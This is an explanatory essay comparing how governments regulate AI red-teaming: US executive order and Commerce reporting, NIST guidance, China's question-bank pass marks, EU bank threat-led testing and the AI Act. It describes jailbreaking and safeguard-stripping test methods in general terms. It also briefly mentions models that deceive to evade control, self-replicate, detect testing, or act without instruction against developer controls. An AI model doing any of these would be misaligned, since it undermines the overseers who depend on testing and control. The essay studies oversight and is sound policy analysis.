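# AI Red-Teaming Rules: Should Governments Prescribe the Method or Only Require the Results?

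## What is AI red-teaming, and which parts of it can a rule fix?

AI red-teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system. Testers try to make the system fail, misbehave or help someone do harm, so that its developer can learn about a weakness before an attacker or a user finds it. A government that wants developers to red-team their models can prescribe the method, or it can leave the method to them and require them to report what they found. There are many options in between, because a red-teaming exercise involves several separate decisions, and a law can prescribe one of them and leave the rest to the developer.

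Much of the later writing borrows its definition from the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump has since rescinded. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out with the developer and under controlled conditions. It said that dedicated "red teams" usually do the work, looking for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. The working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is nearly the same. This wording gives a purpose and a rough setting but doesn't specify which attacks to try, how much effort is required or what counts as success, so two exercises with almost nothing in common can both satisfy it.

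The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy against a blue team. Computer-security specialists adopted it for exercises in which hired attackers try to break into a network, and AI developers took it from them. AI exercises can lose some of the original idea. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a yearly hackers' conference. The organisers had set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Friedler, Singh and colleagues pointed out in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that a list fixed in advance left no room for finding "unknown unknowns". Some participants doubted that the event met the definition of red-teaming.

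### Benchmarks, audits and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored in a fixed way, that anyone can run on many models to compare them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on their work at Microsoft to argue that benchmarks measure harms people already understand, while a red team can explore harms that no dataset covers yet. A human tester can also rephrase a request when the model refuses it, which a static list of prompts cannot do. But many automated tools send prepared prompts to a model and report a percentage, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such methods blur the distinction between red-teaming and safety benchmarking.

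An audit judges whether a company or system meets stated criteria, often by examining records. Red-team findings can serve as evidence in an audit. Friedler and colleagues recommend combining red-teaming with audits, impact assessments and public consultation.

AI red-teaming more closely resembles penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a network or an application, with the owner's permission, to find a way in. AI red teams do some of this too, since AI products run on ordinary software. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that the two practices should merge because real attackers target the weakest part of a system. But much AI red-teaming involves no break-in. Someone who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions may be a paying customer using the normal interface. Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure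 by accident.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop on AI testing that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Elicitation measures what a model can do, while red-teaming tests whether its defences hold, though many real exercises need to do both.

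### One exercise as a chain of choices

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help a novice attack computer systems. Someone has to make at least eight choices before a test can answer that question. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) organises its survey of the field around questions about similar choices.

The developer starts by choosing the risk, and the wording matters. "Cyberattack" covers stealing a neighbour's password as well as shutting down a hospital. In the executive order's list of serious risks, the concern for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts. For cyberattacks, it was a model that enabled powerful operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Testing whether a model helps novices carry out cyberattacks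 would measure a cyber risk, but it would miss much of what the order's cyber clause was about.

Testers must next decide whose attack to imagine. They set this out in a threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses and the people who might exploit or stumble on them. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* treats this as the choice that limits all the others, and illustrates it with a bank vault. A bank that fears cat burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, but if it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it provides personnel files instead, and lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. In the running example, the novice might be a teenager with a free weekend or a new recruit to a criminal gang with months to spare. CSET also notes that the "uplift" an attacker gets from a model depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model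 alone leaves out.

The developer must then pick a version of the model and decide how much access to give. It may have one version without safety training, another that refuses dangerous requests, and a finished product with filters around it. Testing the finished product gives some idea of what a novice could get from it on the day of release, while testing the version without safeguards indicates what the same person might get if the safeguards failed. CSET suggests including both and comparing them in exercises meant to test safeguards. The executive order leaned towards underlying ability, because a model could fall within its category of dangerous "dual-use" models even if users received it with technical safeguards. Decisions about access include whether testers work through a chat window or can connect the model to tools that run code.

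The testers could be real novices, security experts pretending to be novices, or another AI system. An expert knows what to ask next and can spot a wrong answer, so they will probably get more out of the model than a beginner. A real beginner may get stuck on something no expert would consider a step. Neither group suits every purpose, but readers need to know which one did the testing to interpret the result.

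How hard the testers try is also a choice. At DEF CON, testers had 50-minute slots. A patient attacker has longer and can keep repeating a forbidden request. If the request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a hundred, a hundred tries give a 63 percent chance of success.

Scoring perhaps leaves the most room for disagreement. Success might mean that the model answered instead of refusing, that a specialist judged the answer correct and useful, or that the novice got into a practice network. It might also mean that novices with the model did better than novices with only a search engine. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its own safety policies, and Sinha and colleagues report that critics fault much of the research on them for ignoring whether a web search would have found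 the same material. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted result, depends on which of these definitions the testers used.

A person or an AI system also has to score the results. When CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, more than half of the tools that could run tests offered AI systems as judges. None explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI judges were.

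After scoring, the testers decide what to record. A full log includes every prompt and response, so it is tedious to read. A percentage is easy to compare with last year's, but nobody outside the exercise can recalculate it.

Finally, someone has to act on the findings, because a test that leads to no decision may be informative but doesn't make anyone safer. They can delay release, add a filter, retrain the model or accept the risk. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them.

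In computer security, the red team and its client agree on many of these points beforehand in a document called the rules of engagement, which covers scope, threat model and legal limits. AI developers do not routinely do this, and their practice varies widely. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage.

### What a rule can fix

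A legislator can intervene at any of these points. One law might require only that every developer test for cyberattack risk. Another might require real novices, a minimum number of attempts, or access to a version without safeguards. A third might set no rules for the test but require the developer to publish the number of attempts. The table lists the main options, from the most government control to the least.

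| Kind of rule | What the government settles | What the developer still settles in the novice test |
|---|---|---|
| Government runs the test | The whole test, from threat model to score | How to respond to the findings, unless the law settles that too |
| Government prescribes the method | Some or all of the tasks, testers, effort and pass mark | Whatever the prescribed method does not mention |
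| Government names the risks only | That the developer must test for help with cyberattacks | Which novice, which version of the model, how much effort, how to score |
| Government fixes the contents of the report | What the developer must say about its testing, such as the number of attempts | Whether to run this test, and how |
| Government asks for results alone | That the findings reach a regulator or the public | The entire test, and how much to say about it |

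A prescriptive rule specifies some part of the test itself. A rule that names the risks to test for is therefore prescriptive, though only slightly. A disclosure rule requires developers to disclose their findings but lets them choose the test. A reporting standard, which specifies what a report must contain, can accompany either kind of rule.

The choices also affect one another, so a rule about one has consequences for the rest. Fixing the threat model narrows the sensible options for testers and scoring. A reporting rule can affect the testing that comes before it. If developers must disclose the number of attempts, one that has made only 12 has a reason to make more, even though the rule doesn't require it.

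Scholars of regulation, working on older industries, developed a distinction between rules on means, which require a firm to take a particular action, and rules on outcomes, which require it to achieve a particular result. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* gives a requirement to install a hazard warning sign as an example of a rule on means. A requirement that everyone can leave a building within a set time is a rule on outcomes.

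Rules on management require a firm to plan for its own risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how American meat processors must identify the hazards at each stage of production, set their own limits, monitor them and keep records that inspectors can read. Rules on information require a firm to tell people something, for example on a product label.

Each type of rule could apply to the novice test. A rule on means would prescribe the tasks and the number of attempts, while an outcome rule would forbid the release of a model that raised novices' success above some level. A management rule would require the developer to design and maintain its own testing programme, and an information rule would require it to publish what it found. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management rules for AI because the technology is so varied and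 changes so fast, and they list red-teaming among the practices that such a rule could require.

Information rules are the hardest to classify. Coglianese and Lazer classify them by purpose. If a rule is meant to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, and the regulator still has to choose how to secure it. If it is meant to make managers notice the harm their firm causes, disclosure is an elementary form of management regulation. A law that requires firms to report red-team results could have either purpose, which affects what the report should contain. Customers need something they can understand and compare, whereas managers might learn more from a long list of awkward failures.

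Regulators rarely use only one type of rule. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, summarised case studies of pipelines and offshore oil in North America and the North Sea. In every case, regulators used all the designs under study, including detailed prescriptions. He also warned against relying on generic lists of advantages, since a rule's performance depends on the problem, the industry and the regulator's abilities.

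### What a red team can and cannot prove

An inspector can check the evacuation rule with a stopwatch and a drill, but no comparable check exists for a rule that a model must never help a novice attack a computer system. As CSET puts it, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. One transcript in which the model gives working help disproves the claim that it never will, but to prove that claim, testers would have to try every request, in every wording and language, with every tool a user might attach.

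If testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, they can say with about 95 percent confidence that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below 1 percent. For a product with millions of users, a rate near 1 percent may still mean many successful attacks. A more serious limit is that the result applies only to the population of attacks the testers sampled from, which doesn't include an attacker's new trick. *Comparison requires valid measurement* focuses on whether, and under what conditions, an attack success rate can count as a measurement of safety.

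A failed attack is still useful. In the bank example, a vault that stays locked is evidence that the security works, especially if the burglars were good and had all night. But this evidence goes out of date. CSET describes red-team results as a snapshot, since the model, its safeguards and the testers can all change.

A developer that finds a flaw can report the steps that produced it, and someone else can repeat them. When a developer finds nothing, the report is worth about as much as its account of who searched, for what, with what access and for how long. If a rule treats "no flaw found" as a pass and does not control how much effort goes into the search, the easiest way to comply is to search less.

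## How did the United States come to ask for red-team results before it had a method?

Executive Order 14110, whose definition of red-teaming many later writers borrowed, also told the Secretary of Commerce to collect red-team results from companies building the most powerful models. Commerce had 90 days to start collecting them, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had 270 days to write guidelines on how to red-team. Companies would therefore have to report results for about six months before the guidelines were due.

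Writing a method probably needed more time than asking for results. Commerce could send out a questionnaire under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. NIST had to write a draft, ask for comments and revise it, when testers did not agree on what red-teaming was.

### One clause with two kinds of rule

In the first sentence of section 4.2(a)(i)(C), the Biden Administration required developers of "dual-use" models to report how a model had performed in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST" and what they had done to make the model safer.

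The second sentence covered the wait for that guidance. Until NIST had produced it, a company had to include the results of any red-team testing it had conducted on four dangers:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
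- self-replication or propagation

The interim sentence was a disclosure rule that named four subjects in advance. Under it, a company that had spent one afternoon on the novice hacking test and a company that had hired 50 experts for it would each send in whatever results they had. Once NIST had published its guidance, both companies would have to report on tests that followed it. The rule would then be prescriptive, to a degree that depended on what NIST wrote.

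It is less clear whether the clause required anyone to test. The interim sentence did not, because it covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had conducted none could comply by sending nothing. The permanent sentence is more ambiguous. One could argue that it implied a duty to test, since nobody can report a model's performance on a test without running it. But the order told NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to red-team, and the reporting section did not tell developers to do so. When Commerce later set out its Defense Production Act powers in the Federal Register (2024), it listed obtaining information, requiring reports and records, inspecting books and taking sworn testimony, but not ordering a company to run a new experiment. The better reading is that the order required companies to report but left testing voluntary.

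This may have made little difference to the largest developers, since they were already red-teaming. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that OpenAI had hired 50 experts to spend 10 to 40 hours testing GPT-4 before its release. A company that did less testing had no reason under the clause to do more, and even had a small reason not to, because further tests could produce embarrassing results.

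The clause also had no pass mark, so a company could report an alarming result and, as far as this clause was concerned, release the model the next day. Yet Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that companies needed to meet that bar (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

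The four dangers did not match the order's definition of a dual-use model either. The interim list covered biological weapons but not the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in the definition, so it did not require a company to report that its model could help someone make nerve gas. The list also left out models that evade human control through deception, which the definition included. But one item on the list, using "software or tools to influence real or virtual events", was so broad that it could cover a model that books a flight.

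### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, a part of Commerce best known for export controls, carried out the order by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. It sent the survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. Boak reported three days later that the companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. The government could therefore expect the companies to cover similar subjects, but it might not be able to compare their answers easily.

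NIST met its own deadline with a draft. It released *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) on July 26, 2024, the 270th day after the order, and took comments until September 9, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

On September 11 the bureau proposed to turn the one-off survey into a permanent duty. A company would have to email the bureau if, in the past quarter, it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) or acquired a very large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to say so every quarter for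 seven quarters before it could stop.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the order's threshold. So the rule might have produced no red-team results in its first quarter. The bureau put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. The Defense Production Act prohibits publishing the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so officials would have seen them but customers and outside researchers would not.

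Officials had several uses in mind for the results. The Federal Register notice first cites the defence industry's need for reliable models in military equipment, then the danger that enemies or terrorists might misuse the same models. These concerns call for different tests. Testing a model for use in a tank means measuring how often it makes mistakes, while testing for bioterrorism risk means finding the worst it can be made to do.

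The operative text, the part that would have become law, would have required the results of "relevant AI red-team testing" and a description of safety measures. It did not mention NIST's guidance, although NIST had published a draft nearly seven weeks earlier. It also left out the four dangers, which appeared only in the bureau's explanation of why it wanted the information. The bureau did not explain either omission.

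In one respect this made the rule broader than the order's interim sentence. A test of whether a model would help someone make nerve gas could now count, if it was "relevant". The bureau also added a topic that the order's clause lacked, covering other information about safety and reliability and any risks of concern to national security, which could have brought in a danger that nobody had listed. But the rule did not specify who would judge relevance. In practice much would have depended on the bureau's questions, which had to address the listed topics but could go beyond them. The bureau could have put the four dangers back in its questionnaire, or asked about a particular test, without changing the regulation.

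### What the commenters wanted

Comments were due by October 11, 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had already done so for OpenAI and Anthropic. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR supported the proposal but wanted the missing parts put back. Its redraft restored the four dangers and tied the results to NIST's AI 800-1.

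| Text | Results a company must report | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| Order, before NIST's guidance | Any red-team tests it has conducted on the named dangers | Four |
| Order, after NIST's guidance | Relevant tests based on the guidance | None |
| Proposed rule | Relevant tests | None |
| METR's redraft | Relevant tests based on AI 800-1, including any it has conducted on the named dangers | Four |

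METR also noticed a problem with the wording of the order and the proposed rule, which both referred to measures to "improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps with biological weapons, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety". The correction is small, but it suggests that the drafters had not thought through what a high score on such a test would mean.

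METR's suggested questions for the bureau went further. METR suggested that the bureau consider asking for scores on named benchmarks, such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It also suggested asking for studies comparing people who had a model's help with people who did not, including how experienced the participants were and how long they had. METR's redraft let the developer decide whether to test for the four dangers. But if the form asks for a Cybench score, a company that hasn't run Cybench must either run it or leave the answer blank. A reporting form that asks for enough such scores becomes a prescribed set of tests. METR expected new evaluations to supplement or replace the ones it listed.

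Ee and colleagues had raised this kind of ageing with NIST eight months earlier, in February 2024, when it was collecting ideas for its guidance. Writing on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, they argued that guidelines should focus on outcomes rather than specific techniques, because rigid methods could quickly become obsolete. They used "outcome" to mean what should be measured, for example with a benchmark of a model's ability to help someone develop or procure weapons of mass destruction. Developers could still choose how to draw out that ability.

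This division is sensible, but it still involves some prescription, because a benchmark fixes the tasks. It also leaves open how much effort the developer puts in. Ee and colleagues would have left the technique open, but they also wanted NIST to set minimum resources for outside testers and to recommend that developers give those testers enough access and independence.

They also asked NIST to distinguish between the activities that people called red-teaming, which included in-house stress tests, public events like the one at DEF CON, and simulations of a determined attacker. In one simulation, the research organisation RAND assigned 14 teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and others had only the internet, and eight specialists assessed the plans. A rule that requires only "red-team results" would treat this study and the DEF CON event alike.

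The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, focused more on what companies would report than on how they would test. Chaudhry (2024) wrote in the institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that companies usually report an average or median result, which can hide the rare cases that matter most when a single biological attack could be catastrophic. He wanted the bureau to require the raw data or, failing that, the range and distribution of results. He also wanted companies to include anomalous results, which testers sometimes discard as one-off events. Later proposals for what a report should contain include some of the same items.

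Chaudhry asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, covering their expertise, red-teaming experience and any financial ties to the developer, because a clean result from people who know little about biology could give false reassurance. He also wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it, since a quarterly report could arrive months too late. He defined such behaviour as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's planned activities. This requirement would cover some dangers missing from any list, but only if the company recognised what it had found.

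IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* addressed the same timing problem. IAPS wanted the bureau to be able to request reports between quarters, and to open a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties. The proposed rule contained no reporting standards, and IAPS proposed that the bureau bring different groups together to develop them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual instead of quarterly reports, clearer instructions and an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. It said its members thought the bureau had underestimated the work, but gave no figure of its own. The Chamber divided the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours by 15 companies and took the result, 333 hours, as the bureau's maximum for each company. But 333 hours is the lowest average the estimate allows. If only five companies had to report, the average would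 be 1,000 hours.

The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, agreed that the government would benefit from the information but objected to the threshold. It argued that a model that used less computing power could be more dangerous than one that used more, so the threshold should be based on performance. It also wanted adjustments for open-source projects, which may have no clear owner to do the reporting. The argument about computing power is good, but the center did not discuss a drawback of performance thresholds. A company can calculate its computing power before training begins, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it exceeds a performance threshold, and the government would have to say which test counts.

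### The method NIST wrote

On January 15, 2025, NIST issued a second draft of AI 800-1, voluntary guidelines written by its AI Safety Institute, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the additions included appendices on ways to measure misuse risk and on cyber, chemical and biological risks.

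The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) leaves a great deal to the developer. It has seven objectives, such as identifying misuse risks before training a model and measuring them before release. Each objective has a set of practices, which the institute calls "non-exhaustive examples". A developer may use other practices if it can explain why they work at least as well.

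The institute advises developers to give the red team a clear goal and a way to measure success, then compare the team's skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the attacker would have more, the developer can compensate by making the red team's job easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or dividing a hard task into pieces. Like CSET, the institute suggests testing the model with and without safeguards. But the main guidelines do not set a minimum number of attempts or hours for a red team, or a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

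The guidelines in AI 800-1 are more specific about records. For each exercise, the developer should document the risks, the red team's goal, its members' expertise, the time, resources and access they had, and how far they succeeded. Two companies that followed these guidelines could still run very different tests of the novice hacker, but a reader would at least know who did the testing and for how long. This makes AI 800-1 more like a reporting standard than the testing method that the order seemed to call for.

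AI 800-1 also has a narrower scope than the order. The guidelines cover deliberate misuse of a model and exclude accidents. A model that copied itself to another computer with no malicious user involved would probably fall outside them, even though self-replication was one of the four dangers on the interim list. If AI 800-1 had replaced that list, companies might have lost their clearest instruction to report tests for self-replication, unless NIST wrote further guidance.

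### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft appeared, which removed the instruction behind the proposed rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. Its general authority to collect information under the Defense Production Act came from an older order, so the revocation did not by itself prevent another survey.

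The AI Safety Institute had also linked AI 800-1 to the National AI Initiative Act and to a presidential memorandum of October 2024, and NIST continued to take comments until March 15, 2025. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, lists the document's status from that date as "processing consultation". NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

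Commerce needed only 88 days to send companies a mandatory survey, while NIST was still working on a draft after more than 14 months. A government can therefore start asking for results before it has settled on a method. It is much harder to judge whether the results were useful. The secrecy provisions prevent outsiders from checking whether any company reported a danger beyond the four in the order, or tested more thoroughly because it knew that officials would read the results. No company ever had to report under finished guidance, so there are no such reports to compare with the ones that companies produced by their own methods. The bureau also never had to decide, under a final rule, what to do about a company that completed its paperwork but tested poorly.

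The federal government has since returned to AI testing, including in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, and some of its requests are still voluntary. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents. One of the ten is to notify the government. The incidents include significant actions that an agent takes without being told to and that compromise the developer's controls.

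## What do rules that specify the testing require?

China's standards set how many questions a developer must put to its model and what share of the answers must be safe. European rules for banks set how long a simulated attack lasts and how much experience the attackers need, but let the attackers decide how to break in. The EU's AI Act is less specific about method. The framework the White House completed in August 2026 is voluntary and largely secret.

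### China: 2,000 questions and a 90 percent pass mark

Under measures from 2023, companies in China must file certain public AI services with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out the safety assessment that goes with the filing and lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power and harm to the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven personal rights such as privacy. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

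The company builds three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and scores the model's answers.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that cover the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

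Without the third bank, a model could pass by refusing everything. The questions in it must cover China's political system, culture, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a model can't simply avoid politics. The 2024 document requires three samples from the 2,000-question bank, one scored by people, one by a keyword search and one by a classification model. The model being tested needs at least 90 percent on each.

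TC260 left the company to write the questions. It asked for at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so a company with the minimum bank of 2,000 questions can distribute the other 870 as it likes. The company should update the bank every month, and it must assess the model again after an important upgrade. But the document does not specify how skilled the question writers must be, or how often they should rephrase a question that the model refuses, so a company could probably write an easy test if it wanted to.

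The 90 percent mark applies to the whole sample, so a model can pass while failing every question on a rare topic. Suppose a company has 2,000 questions, of which 20 are about disclosing trade secrets. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of those, so a model that gave away the secret every time would lose only one percentage point. This may be tolerable for minor faults, but it would be far too lenient for a danger such as help with a biological weapon, where one useful answer might be enough to cause a disaster.

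Biological weapons are not among the 31 risks. TC260 did ask companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no questions, sample or pass mark for any of these. The novice hacking test has no obvious place in the scheme either, although an official could perhaps fit it under national security or content that other laws prohibit.

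A company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For each provision, the company records whether it conforms or that the provision does not apply. If it used a safety measure other than the one in the document, it can explain the measure and offer proof that it works equally well. For an in-house assessment, the legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part must all sign the report, which gives senior people a reason to read it. The legal representative may also fill one of the other two roles.

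The company submits the report when it files. TC260 did not require publication, so customers and outside researchers have no right to see the questions or the scores. A company that fails some provisions must conclude that it has "partially met" the requirements, but the document does not specify what officials should do next.

The national standard GB/T 45654, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), succeeded this document and took effect on November 1, 2025. It has the same 31 risks and the same numbers as in the table. It keeps the 90 percent mark among its main requirements but moves the question banks, the sample sizes and both refusal rates into an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text now requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and answer the rest.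 The main text no longer includes the passage on deception, self-replication and weapons.

China has become slightly less prescriptive about method on paper, but this may not have changed much in practice. The Standardization Administration of China's standard is recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, but it supports the filing process, so a company that wants officials to accept its filing has good reason to use the reference method. CSET, which translated the standard, was unsure how enforceable the stricter measures were, given that Chinese developers compete fiercely and revise their models quickly.

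Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard. They know which tests are practical, but they also benefit from tests that their own models can pass.

The Chinese method is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming as most testers understand it. The government controls which subjects are tested, how much testing is done and what the pass mark is, but it has little control over how hard anyone tries to make the model fail.

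### European banks: at least 12 weeks of attack

European financial regulators control testing effort much more closely. Their rules come from TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank introduced in 2018 for simulated attacks on financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the security of financial firms' computer systems, has since made such tests, which it calls "threat-led penetration testing", compulsory for the most important firms, generally once every three years.

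The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules for threat-led testing and follows the TIBER-EU method. An ordinary penetration test often examines a single system. In a threat-led test, the red team uses the methods of criminals or states that could plausibly target the bank. It attacks the bank's live systems and may deceive its staff.

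Only a small control team inside the bank, its management and a few outsiders know about the test. They refer to it by a code name where they can, and they keep it secret from the bank's defenders, known as the blue team. The Commission reasons that people who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. AI testers have a similar problem when a model detects that it is probably being tested.

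The European Union's rules divide the work into stages, most of them with deadlines:

| Stage | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank sends a project plan within three months of the authority's notice, and a description of the test's scope within six |
| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios, from which the head of the control team picks at least three |
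| Attack | The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks and reports its progress every week |
| Closure | The red team reports within four weeks and the blue team within ten, and both sides replay the attack together |
| Remediation | The bank sends a summary and a plan for repairs within eight weeks of hearing that the reports are complete |

The financial authority takes part at every stage. It can object to the choice of testers, and it must approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan before the red team starts. The Commission based the 12-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, where testers needed enough time to complete every stage of an attack. By comparison, the outside experts OpenAI hired to test GPT-4 spent 10 to 40 hours on it.

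The rules are just as specific about who does the testing. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. They must also supply at least five references and carry insurance. In exceptional cases a bank may hire testers who don't meet these requirements, provided that it reduces the resulting risks and records how. According to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, banks that EU law classes as significant must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must use external testers for every third test.

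The authorities don't prescribe the attacks. The scenarios depend on who might want to rob or sabotage a particular bank, and the red team decides how to carry them out. At most one scenario may depart from known threats. It can involve an invented attack that seems plausible given where threats are heading, but the bank doesn't have to include one.

If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network. The red team can then test the internal systems instead of spending the whole test on a strong outer defence. AI 800-1 suggests similar help for AI red teams.

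At the end, the authority attests that the test met the requirements, and a bank can receive this attestation even if the attackers reached every target. The bank must still explain the cause of each weakness, propose a fix, name the staff or department responsible and describe the risk of leaving it unfixed. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep the officials who manage a test out of other supervision of the same bank during the test, because the test is meant to help the bank learn.

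This is a sensible way to treat a search for flaws. A bank that doesn't need a clean result to pass has less to gain from a weak search. It would also have trouble arranging one, because the authority checks the testers' experience and the length of the attack. The Chinese standards, by contrast, base passing on a score and largely let the company that wants to pass decide how hard the questions are.

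The public learns very little from the European tests. The reports go to the bank, the testers and the authorities, and testers may not disclose results without authorisation. Britain has a similar scheme, CBEST, and the Bank of England publishes anonymised summaries of its results. These describe recurring problems such as poor patching and weak control over who can access which systems. The summaries suggest that the tests find real weaknesses, but they can't show how much safer the banks became, because there is no comparable group of untested banks.

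AI regulators could fairly easily copy the minimum duration, the requirements for testers and the lack of a pass mark. The timetable would be harder to copy because a developer might replace the model before the repair plan was ready. If everyone used the full time allowed and the intelligence work took its typical four weeks, about 60 weeks would pass between the authority's notice and the repair plan, not counting time for approvals.

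Threat intelligence is another difficulty. Criminals attack banks constantly, so analysts can study what they do. Nobody has a comparable record of people using AI models to build biological weapons, so testers must rely much more on imagination when they assess that danger. The novice hacking test falls in between, because investigators can study how real novices already use AI tools.

### The EU AI Act: conditions for a good test

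Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks.

The article refers to "standardised protocols" but sets no tasks, hours or pass mark, so it is less specific than the Chinese question banks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that choose to sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the others must show this in some other way. Meta refused to sign when the code came out.

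The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

An appendix on model evaluations requires signatories to try to draw out a model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could. They must give qualified evaluators enough computing power, staff and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Signatories must also involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

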